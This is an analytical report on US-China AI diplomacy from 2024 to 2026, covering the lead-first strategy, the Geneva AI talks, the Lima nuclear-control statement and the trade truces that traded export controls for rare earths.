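# Whether the United States turned its AI lead into bargaining leverage with China

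## What the strategy promised and how to tell whether the promise was kept

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems. Since 2024, some influential American writers and company leaders have argued that the democracies should first gain a clear lead in advanced AI and then negotiate with China from strength. The plan goes by several names, but this report calls it the "lead-first strategy". It rests on the claim that being ahead in AI gives Washington leverage, which is the ability to get a concession by offering or withholding something the other side wants. Proponents say this leverage could get Beijing to accept rules it would otherwise reject.

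By early December 2026 the United States and China had an official dialogue on AI, an agreed channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and a reported understanding on military AI. They had published no agreement limiting how either country builds advanced AI. Judging whether the American lead secured any of this, or could have secured more, requires knowing what the strategy promised.

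An American lead over China in AI can mean better models or more computing power, usually called compute. People usually measure the lead in models in months. A large lead in compute does not necessarily mean an equally large lead in models.

### A deal after the race is won

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the starkest version of the plan in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any person, to arrive and to work as a weapon. He argues that billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a country whose models are one to three years ahead might defeat its rival as thoroughly as the American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. The leading country might even find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces.

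He thinks an early treaty would collapse because coming first would matter so much. He contrasts it with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads and would have gained little by secretly building more. A government that secretly broke a limit on AI might gain a decisive edge within months, and each side would expect the other to try.

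Aschenbrenner relies on lead time instead of the treaty. With a lead of two months, the United States would rush through the most dangerous stage of development for fear of China, but with about two years, it could stop for, say, six months to make sure it can control what it has built. He calls this cashing in part of the lead.

The offer to China would come once it was clear that the United States would win decisively. Chinese leaders would then see that talking was their only option, and Washington would want to talk to head off a last attempt at sabotage. The United States would promise not to interfere in its adversaries' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the adversaries would accept safety norms and a nonproliferation regime to stop the most dangerous technology from spreading.

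The deal offers something to each side, but Aschenbrenner's chapter on China covers it in only three sentences. It leaves out who would inspect whom and what would hold a victorious United States to its promise. His plan also relies on the same lead for both safety work and bargaining, so each month Washington uses to make its own systems safe takes a month off the lead that is meant to bring China to negotiate.

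### The entente

Four months later, Dario Amodei set out the same idea in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models. He called the idea an "entente strategy" and described it as his current guess at the best approach. In a footnote, he credits the name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute with close ties to the military.

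Under the strategy, a coalition of democracies secures its AI supply chain and builds bigger systems fast, while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This gives the coalition a clear, perhaps temporary, advantage, which it turns into military superiority. Amodei calls this the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition offers to more and more countries in exchange for their support. He likens it to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grows, its worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else. They stop competing with the democracies, and in return they receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent. If all goes well, the result is an "eternal 1991", a lasting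 version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Amodei asks for much more than Aschenbrenner, who wants China to accept limits on a technology but would leave its government alone. Amodei wants adversaries to give up competing, and in the same essay he hopes AI will carry free information into autocracies through channels their rulers cannot block. A Chinese official who read both essays would have good reason to doubt any promise of noninterference.

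Corr (2025), an admirer of the strategy, proposes in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* to offer China AI-enhanced civilian goods and services if it ends its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. Under this plan, AI would then defeat Chinese censorship and help citizens win democratic reforms. None of these terms would limit how China builds AI.

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, Amodei also made a safety argument for a lead. If the two countries were neck and neck at every stage, he said, it would be rational for both to keep pushing and nothing would stop them. A lead would give the country in front room to be careful. This is a weaker claim than the one about bargaining, and a lead could make it true even if China signed and conceded nothing. Critics such as the physicist Max Tegmark reject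 the entente outright; his *The AGI Entente Delusion* calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

### What became of the negotiation

Anthropic returned to the subject on 14 May 2026, the day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping opened a summit in Beijing. Its *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In the one the company wants, Washington has tightened its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months.

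The paper still includes negotiation with China, but in a reduced form. Anthropic calls the American lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states. In its preferred future, the United States gains "significant leverage" to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese AI experts, which it thinks are most likely to succeed when the American lead in capabilities is large.

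But Anthropic leaves out the deal. It ends by recommending that the United States close the gaps in the chip controls, stop Chinese labs from copying American models, and promote American AI abroad. None of these involves an offer to China, and the company does not say which limits on AI it would want Beijing to accept. It is also hard to tell when bargaining would begin. Aschenbrenner expected it to start once American victory became clear, but Anthropic warns against imagining any finish line and expects the contest to continue.

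Amodei's own position changed more from essay to essay. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes a coalition whose members share chips freely, deny them to adversaries and reject AI-powered repression. Ideally the whole world would join, but if it does not, the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression. China could in principle apply, though hardly under its present system, and the essay does not propose talks with it.

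By September Amodei wanted a slowdown in AI development that China would have to agree to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could catch up. According to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would take China's cooperation, and that the United States should meanwhile keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked from Beijing's side what cooperation on safety would consist of while Washington withholds computing power. The November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier,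 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned to principles for AI legislation.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August 2026, recommends extending the American lead both to buy time for managing risks and to increase leverage in international negotiations. That same month, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying that each side follows them.

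### What officials took from it

American officials had made keeping a lead their goal before Aschenbrenner published his plan in June 2024. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies such as advanced chips, and the Commerce Department introduced sweeping chip controls the next month. Biden's officials also opened AI talks with China in May 2024. Statements from either administration about using the lead to bargain for limits on AI are much harder to find.

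Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, came closest to stating the promise. Speaking from the Beijing summit in May 2026, he said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead", and doubted that the same talks would happen if China were as far ahead, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He expected the talks to produce a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors. In the same interview, he said the United States would put in its own best practices and values and then roll them out to the world, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026).

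That sounds like Aschenbrenner, who also wanted America to set safety norms for everyone else. But Bessent credited the American lead only with starting a conversation. He didn't mention anything China would give up or receive, and the people he wanted to restrain were third parties. His account of China's motives is also impossible to check. Xi has been calling for a global framework on AI governance for his own reasons, so Beijing might well have come to talk even without the American lead.

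In other remarks, the lead was the goal. Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that Bessent named China getting ahead as America's biggest risk on AI. On 8 September he dismissed a pause in AI development, saying "the Chinese won't pause". He assumed China would refuse, which a negotiation would test. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that recorded the remark, thought the administration was still obliged to raise the pace of development with Beijing.

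Trump went further and reversed the strategy's logic by giving the American lead as his reason for avoiding limits. For Aschenbrenner, a lead allows a country to slow down and to ask its rival for limits. On 13 September Trump played down calls to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News. At his White House meeting with Xi later that month, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report on a later speech by Bessent.

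### Why chips matter most

If the United States wants to bargain with its AI lead, chips are the main thing it can withhold. Training and running advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. China has plenty of the other resources it needs. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate banking committee, listed its engineers, energy, AI companies and a government able to mobilise resources behind them, but still judged that compute would probably be decisive. Chhabra (2025), who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House before joining Anthropic, told the Senate foreign relations committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. He added that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or fast enough.

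The strategy uses export controls, which require a company to get a licence from the US government before sending certain chips, chipmaking tools or software to China. The government often refuses. The rules also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Export controls are useful in a negotiation because a government can tighten them, relax them or grant exceptions one buyer at a time.

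The controls do seem to be having an effect. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the compute shortage at Chinese labs partly to the controls and partly to a lack of capital. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Anthropic benefits when competing Chinese labs run short of compute, so its enthusiasm for the controls deserves some skepticism, but it openly acknowledges their gaps. Smugglers get around the rules; in one case prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China. And because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, Chinese companies can rent time on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.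 Each of these routes reduces the leverage Washington gains by refusing to sell chips. China can also respond with its own controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons.

Chips are what China most obviously wants from the American lead, but they are also the basis of that lead, so each one sold to China narrows the margin in compute. The strategy's texts do not resolve this problem. Aschenbrenner and Amodei avoid it by offering the future benefits of AI instead, which China could not receive for years and would have to trust the United States to deliver. Amodei and Anthropic both want the chip controls kept or tightened, which leaves a negotiator with little to offer now.

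### Four questions for each case

The record from 2024 to 2026 consists of talks, truces, chip sales and summits, and it is easy to read too much into any of them. The same four questions can be put to each:

1. Did the United States hold something China wanted because of its lead?
2. Did it offer that thing, or threaten to withhold it?
3. Did it ask for a safety concession in return?
4. Did China concede something it would otherwise have refused?

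A Chinese concession counts only if the United States won it because of its AI lead. Washington can also press Beijing in other ways, such as tariffs, and a concession won with tariffs is evidence that tariffs work. To count, the pressure has to come from the lead, through chips, chipmaking tools, access to models or a promise to share what the models can do.

A safety concession is a limit or an outside check on how a government builds or uses advanced AI. Shipments of rare earths or purchases of American crops may be valuable, but a government that sells chips to get them has used its leverage for something other than safety.

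It is hardest to establish whether China would have refused without the US lead in AI, since nobody can rerun a summit under those conditions. If an offer of chips led Beijing to accept a proposal it had previously rejected, that points to leverage, but its agreement shows very little if it had already been asking for the same thing. It also matters whether both governments record the concession in their readouts, the summaries each publishes after a meeting, because these often differ.

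If Washington offered chips in return for limits on AI and got nothing, that would count against the strategy. If it never asked, the case leaves open what China might have granted. Supporters can also fairly reply that the United States does not yet have the lead they called for. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of around two years in models and Anthropic wants 12 to 24 months, but in May 2026 Anthropic put the actual margin at "at least several months". The record can therefore show whether the United States tried to use its existing lead to bargain for safety, but not what it could obtain with an overwhelming one.

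If all four answers are yes, the result is a safety bargain, in which a government accepts limits or outside checks on its advanced AI and gets something in return. Aschenbrenner's model is the US offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime. Under the 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. The treaty is a good example of such a bargain but a weaker precedent for dealing with a rival, since the Soviet Union joined as a nuclear power and kept its arsenal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) sketches what an AI equivalent might take. He argues that Beijing will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries.

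A risk-reduction measure, such as a hotline, a notification or a shared statement, is more modest. It lowers the chance of an accident or misunderstanding but leaves each side free to build what it likes. One example is the direct channel for serious AI incidents that Bessent described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government is to alert the other to such incidents, but neither has to change how it trains or uses a model. These warnings are useful to a country whether it is ahead or behind, so China's agreement to the channel is weak evidence that it agreed because of the American lead.

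## The 2024 Geneva talks and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons

The Biden administration held the first official AI talks with China in Geneva, a month before Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. It got its one notable result, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, a month after Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*. Nobody in the White House was carrying out either man's plan, but officials had something to bargain with because the United States was ahead in computing power and Beijing badly wanted the chip controls lifted. Their dealings with Xi Jinping's government are therefore a fair first test of whether the United States could turn its AI lead into bargaining leverage.

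### From Woodside to Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should bring experts together to discuss the risks of advanced AI. (Chinese documents call this the San Francisco meeting.) In April 2024 Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, and Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, agreed to hold a first formal meeting, according to a Reuters story carried by DT Next, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May.

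The two governments described the agenda differently before the Geneva talks. The day before they met, the White House promised an exchange of views on how each government understands and tries to manage the risks of advanced AI (*Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, 2024). The Chinese foreign ministry listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*, 2024). The last item gave the Chinese delegation room to bring up export controls.

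American officials seem to have expected this. One told reporters before the talks that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" and that they would not promote joint research. The official also wanted to tell Beijing directly that its rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led a team of American officials from the White House, State and Commerce. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. This list appears in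 the ministry's account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the trouble that followed to the choice of delegates. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The list of delegates only partly supports this, since several of the Chinese agencies work on technology. But Beijing chose a diplomat who handles relations with the United States to chair its side, which suggests that it saw the meeting as part of its wider dispute with Washington. The Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, also had officials in the room, so if nobody discussed a trade involving chips, it was because the White House had ruled one out.

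The Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which draws on accounts from four people who attended the Geneva talks, describes a large American delegation that arrived with high hopes and abruptly lost them. The Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI, systems that slip out of human control, as academic. They quickly turned to the export controls, which Beijing regards as another attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

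The readouts match that account. In a White House statement of the same title (2024), issued the day after the talks, the administration called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said it had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but didn't mention the argument about chips. The Chinese government's version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), included that argument as a "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" and omitted the accusation of misuse. It also named the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, implying that two countries shouldn't settle the rules between themselves, especially in a forum where one of them is ahead. An Associated Press report, PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, compared the two summaries and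 noted the tension in both. Neither government announced an agreement.

Later assessments of the Geneva talks range from lukewarm to scathing. Sullivan, who had a stake in the talks, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) that they produced no significant results, but says both sides identified critical risks that needed more work. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings, called the effort "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they would achieve. In September 2026 Center himself discussed his doubts about that month's summit in *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon, 2026).

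Hass is surely right about the preparation, but it can't have been the whole problem. China wanted to talk about chips, and the United States refused to. Careful groundwork would have exposed that disagreement in April, a few weeks earlier, but wouldn't have resolved it.

### Why no second round followed

Neither side broke off the talks. Sullivan met Wang near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, and according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions a discussion of next steps on AI safety and other promises made at Woodside, but no second round. None took place under Biden. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an essay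 on why the two countries should work together on AI safety, the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao (2026) notes that they went two years without a formal dialogue on the subject.

The dispute that had spoiled the Geneva talks remained unresolved in August. Wang urged the United States to stop suppressing Chinese science and technology, and he told Sullivan that "acting from a position of strength" was the wrong way for countries to deal with each other. His remark came close to rejecting the lead-first strategy by name, though a government under pressure would say this whether or not the pressure was working. Sullivan answered that Washington would continue to prevent uses of advanced American technology that threatened its security.

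The American election also made a second round uncertain. As early as May 2024, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. Chinese officials could also see from the polls that Trump might win, which gave them reason to save any concession for the next president. Beijing evidently did not save them all, since Xi made one to Biden in November, eleven days after Trump had won.

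The useful discussion between the United States and China may have moved away from the broad talks on AI, which lapsed after one day. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the two governments launched a working group in 2024 on nuclear command and control, the systems and procedures through which leaders order a nuclear strike. The talks on this much narrower subject made progress.

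### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has "stressed" instead of "affirmed", but the English wording of the clause is otherwise the same. That almost never happens with readouts, and it means the two sides had negotiated the words.

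The American and Chinese texts differ more in the sentences around the nuclear clause. According to the White House, the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed that both sides should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese ministry left out both points, so the nuclear clause was the only part of the American text suggesting restraint that it published. It also kept the parts about international cooperation and "AI for good for all".

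The Lima statement's clause on human control of nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI. Its meaning is clear enough, because both governments put it in their paragraph on AI, and Xinhua's report *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) added the words "instead of AI". However, nobody defined "human control", and the clause applies only to the decision to use a weapon.

Before anyone decides to use nuclear weapons, satellites and radars pick up what may be a launch, analysts work out whether it is real, planners choose targets, and staff draw up options and recommend one. AI could do any of this without breaching the Lima sentence. A president with a few minutes to act might see a screen on which software has put the likelihood of an attack at 98 percent and highlighted one response. If he approved it, a human would have made the decision, but it is unclear whether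 he would have controlled it in any sense that would reassure people. A machine's mistake could do the most harm in early warning. The Lima sentence also leaves out conventional weapons, including any that might be aimed at the other side's nuclear forces.

The two governments also provided no way to check compliance. Sullivan later pointed out that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, which have detectable signatures, but can't count algorithms in the same way or work out everything an algorithm can do. To verify the Lima sentence, they would need to examine the software inside a nuclear command system, and it is hard to imagine either government allowing the other to do that. Kimmel recalls a similar promise from 2015, when the two countries agreed not to conduct hacking intended to steal trade secrets for their companies. He says it was short-lived and unenforceable because neither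 side trusted the other to judge "intent". Compliance with the Lima sentence depends on "control", which would be no easier to judge.

The statement's survival also depended on the next president. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement it, he said, "No, obviously not." The two countries took up human control of military AI again in 2026, under Trump.

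### How the two sides got there

Sullivan had already said in June 2023, before the Woodside summit, that the White House would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. On 2 May 2024, two weeks before the Geneva talks, State Department arms control official Paul Dean told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had all committed to human control over such decisions and that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, as The Japan Times (2024) reported.

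Sullivan says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. He adds that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so accepting it would distance China somewhat from Russia. Neither reason has much to do with AI or with which country was ahead in it.

China had certainly not made the statement when Dean asked for it, but exactly what it had refused before Lima is less clear. At Sullivan's Lima briefing, recorded in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter said that China had declined a few months earlier to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul ruling out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan didn't dispute the premise, but said he couldn't speak for Chinese decision-making. When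 pressed, he said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." If Beijing did turn down the Seoul text, it may have objected to the forum, or to embarrassing Russia in public, rather than to the idea that people should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

The evidence on other proposals from the same period is better. In November 2023 American officials suggested that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and take steps to avoid clashes in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports, citing Senate testimony, that by May 2024 China had given no substantive response and had declined a follow-up meeting. Unlike the Lima sentence, which Beijing accepted, launch notifications and a hotline would have required Chinese officers to share information with Americans or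 talk to them by phone.

The Lima sentence changed nothing for the United States. In Keaten's AP report *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that the United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop on nuclear use and that China's military had not. US policy as Dean described it is also firmer than the Lima wording. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," Fox News quoted him as saying, and he said the United States had declared this publicly with Britain and France. Those three governments had each said what they would or would not do, whereas the presidents in Lima agreed that there was a "need" for human control but did not promise it.

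China made the statement for the first time, as NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) noted, and Biden gave up nothing to get it. This was a good result for Biden, and Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called it a big victory for him.

### Whether the lead helped

Even if China moved and the United States did not, there is little sign that the American lead in AI was the reason. Nobody offered Xi chips in Lima. Biden told him that the United States would keep preventing others from using its advanced technology against it, and Sullivan told reporters that the export controls would stay until the end of Biden's term and that he would urge the next administration to keep them. Xi complained about the controls the same day. He said that neither country should suppress the other from a "position of strength" or deny it development to keep its own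 lead, and that "small yard, high fences" was no way for a major country to behave.

That phrase was the administration's own name for its policy, a strict ban on selling China a small number of technologies with military uses. In an interview with The Wire China, *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan explained that a large lead in compute would help the United States keep and extend its lead in developing AI, above all for national security. The controls were meant to maintain that lead, and he doesn't describe them as something to exchange for Chinese promises on safety.

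Sullivan does describe one way in which the controls worked as leverage. By keeping them narrow, the administration was telling Beijing that it could go further and was choosing not to, so Beijing should be careful how hard it hit back. Sullivan thinks this worked, since China answered with restrictions on gallium, germanium and similar materials that he calls "quite manageable". If he is right, Biden's officials kept China's retaliation mild by holding back controls they could have imposed, and this protected the controls they already had.

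The administration tightened the chip controls again in December 2024, a few weeks after Lima. This would have looked like a betrayal if the nuclear statement had been part of a bargain over chips, but Sullivan had said publicly on the day of the agreement that the policy would continue. The timing fits what American officials had said since before Geneva, that chips and AI safety were separate subjects.

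Beijing never accepted the separation in principle, and its delegates in Geneva spent their time attacking it. But Xi went along with it once in practice, when he agreed to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons while the controls stayed in place. The controls may still have made agreement on everything else harder. A Chinese official who believes Washington wants to hold China back will distrust a US proposal to limit AI. Sullivan seems to have understood this, given his remark about traps.

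Several experts still defend keeping chip controls out of AI safety talks. Singer says Washington should reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, in 2026 as in 2024. Kimmel wants export controls kept to the economic channels where the two governments already discuss them. There is a good argument for this, since China could use the chips for years while the United States had no reliable way to check the promises it got in return. But a government that won't trade chip controls has to win concessions on their merits or offer something else. Biden's officials argued on the merits and got the single sentence agreed in Lima.

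China would have gained very little American restraint by agreeing to the rule, because the United States had publicly bound itself to it two years earlier. This weakens the case that the American lead in AI mattered even without a bargain. A country that is behind has reason to fear what the leader will automate and might welcome a rule that binds both, but Sullivan's own account of the negotiation centers on mistrust and Russia.

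### Was it worth having?

The simplest explanation is that China agreed because it had no wish to do otherwise. Scharre had called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" on the day of the Geneva talks. Sullivan himself admits that the statement may sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit" and that hardly any reasonable person would argue for the opposite, and he told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing the weapons to AI. Leaders don't generally want to give away the power to start a nuclear war. China also says it would never use nuclear weapons first, and a country that fires only after an attack has less need of a machine that can decide in seconds. (That argument has a hole in it. A government afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike might find automatic retaliation rather tempting.)

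However, the sentence still took over a year, which is a long time for an easy agreement. Sullivan defends it by saying that "you need to start somewhere". He was less worried that someone would automate a launch than that two nuclear powers with powerful AI would find it extremely hard, or impossible, to agree on "basically anything". The statement showed that they could manage some of the risk together while competing as hard as before. An article from CEPA, an American think tank, cited his briefing as evidence that the two sides had been discussing nuclear weapons in far more depth than outsiders had guessed. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, rates the results of the talks as modest and the Lima statement as the most significant of them.

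People who have negotiated with China also think the subject is unusually promising. Kimmel asked seven former American officials to rate twelve possible topics for AI safety talks, and only two scored above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample is tiny and drawn from his own contacts. Even a larger one wouldn't settle the argument, because a topic can be feasible precisely because neither side has to give up much to reach an agreement.

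The Lima statement was a first step, and its value depends on what follows. Sullivan said in Lima that he was not predicting further steps, and with two months left in office he had little chance to take any. The statement did give later negotiators agreed wording that both governments had published, which is more than the Geneva talks gave them. It also put China on record, so a Chinese official who wanted to argue for automating the decision to use nuclear weapons would have to explain away his own president's words.

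### The four questions

The United States' lead in AI gave it something that China wanted. Chinese officials showed this by raising the chip controls in Geneva, again in August, and in Lima.

The United States did not offer to relax its chip export controls, or threaten to tighten them if China refused to cooperate on AI safety. It withheld the chips throughout, and would not have released them in return for any agreement on AI.

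For more than a year, the United States asked China for a safety concession, the pledge of human control over nuclear weapons. It did not offer chips or anything else that came from its AI lead in return.

China made a concession by agreeing to a statement it had declined to make six months earlier. But the statement limits very little, nobody can verify compliance, and Sullivan's account gives no reason to think China would have refused it if the two countries had been equal in AI. As a shared statement, it belongs with the risk-reduction measures. The Biden administration kept the lead and asked for safety without offering to trade one for the other, so its record doesn't show what Beijing would have conceded in exchange for chips.

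## The trade truces of 2025 and the exchange of export controls for rare earths

Biden's officials had refused to bargain with their technology controls. Less than five months into Donald Trump's second term, American negotiators in London agreed to lift restrictions on chip-design software, jet-engine parts and other goods so that China would release rare earths. In October 2025 Trump and Xi struck a similar bargain over a bigger export-control rule. The lead-first strategy needs a president who will ease technology controls to get something from Beijing, and Trump did so to get minerals and a pause in the trade war.

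### Geneva, May 2025

On 2 April 2025 Trump ordered steep new tariffs, and China answered with its own. On 4 April China also put seven rare earths under export controls, according to *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Chinese companies now needed a government licence to sell these metals abroad. Within days each country's tariffs on the other had passed 100 percent.

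Negotiators met in Geneva and published their terms on 12 May. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), the United States kept 10 points of the 2 April tariff, suspended another 24 points for 90 days, and removed its increases of 8 and 9 April. China did the same with its matching tariffs. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) put the cut at 115 points on each side, so each side removed 91 points outright and could restore the other 24 in August.

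China also promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The United States made no matching promise. Its fact sheet stated that other American measures would remain in place, and the joint statement contains nothing on American export controls or on AI.

The two governments soon quarrelled over that Chinese promise. Beijing stayed in the agreement but kept its licensing system and issued licences slowly. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and other officials accused it of choking off critical minerals, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Trump accused it of violating the deal. Washington answered with new export restrictions, which China's commerce ministry called a serious breach of the Geneva agreement, according to *China, US step up efforts to implement London framework outcomes* (Song, 2025).

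The text of the deal supported the American complaint more than the Chinese one. China had imposed its rare-earth controls on 4 April, within the period its promise covered. But the statement did not name rare earths, and because the licensing also delayed buyers in Europe and Japan, China could argue that it was not a measure against the United States. The Chinese complaint had to rest on the spirit of the deal, because Washington had promised only to cut tariffs.

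### London, June 2025

With rare earths running short, the Trump administration looked for things it could withhold in return. In the weeks after Geneva, the Commerce Department restricted exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts, chemicals, nuclear materials and ethane, a component of natural gas. According to TTNews' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, the department imposed some of these restrictions without telling officials at other agencies who would normally take part. On 28 May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would also start revoking Chinese students' visas.

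Of these measures, the software restriction had the most to do with AI. An advanced chip has billions of transistors, and engineers need specialised software, known as electronic design automation, to arrange and check them. The leading suppliers are two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens of Germany. A Chinese firm trying to design a substitute for Nvidia's chips would want their software, so restricting it let Washington use its lead in chip technology to put pressure on China. The restrictions on ethane and jet engines also put pressure on China, but they didn't depend on that lead.

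The Commerce Department told the software companies that their shipments carried an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China. It also gave a military reason for restricting ethane, while loaded tankers sat idle in American ports. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was more candid on television. He said that China had used rare-earth magnets as leverage, and that the United States had used leverage of its own to show that it could "annoy you back equally".

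The two delegations met in London on 9 and 10 June. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had already described the exchange he expected: China would shake hands on lifting its restrictions, the United States would ease its export controls at once, and China would release the rare earths "in volume" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Lutnick gave much the same account afterwards, saying the American measures would come down as China approved the licences (Lawless and Moritsugu, 2025, *U.S. and China agree on framework to resolve trade dispute*). He also said Washington had imposed them "when those rare earths were not coming" (Holton, Smout and colleagues, 2025, *US, China reach framework deal to ease export restrictions*).

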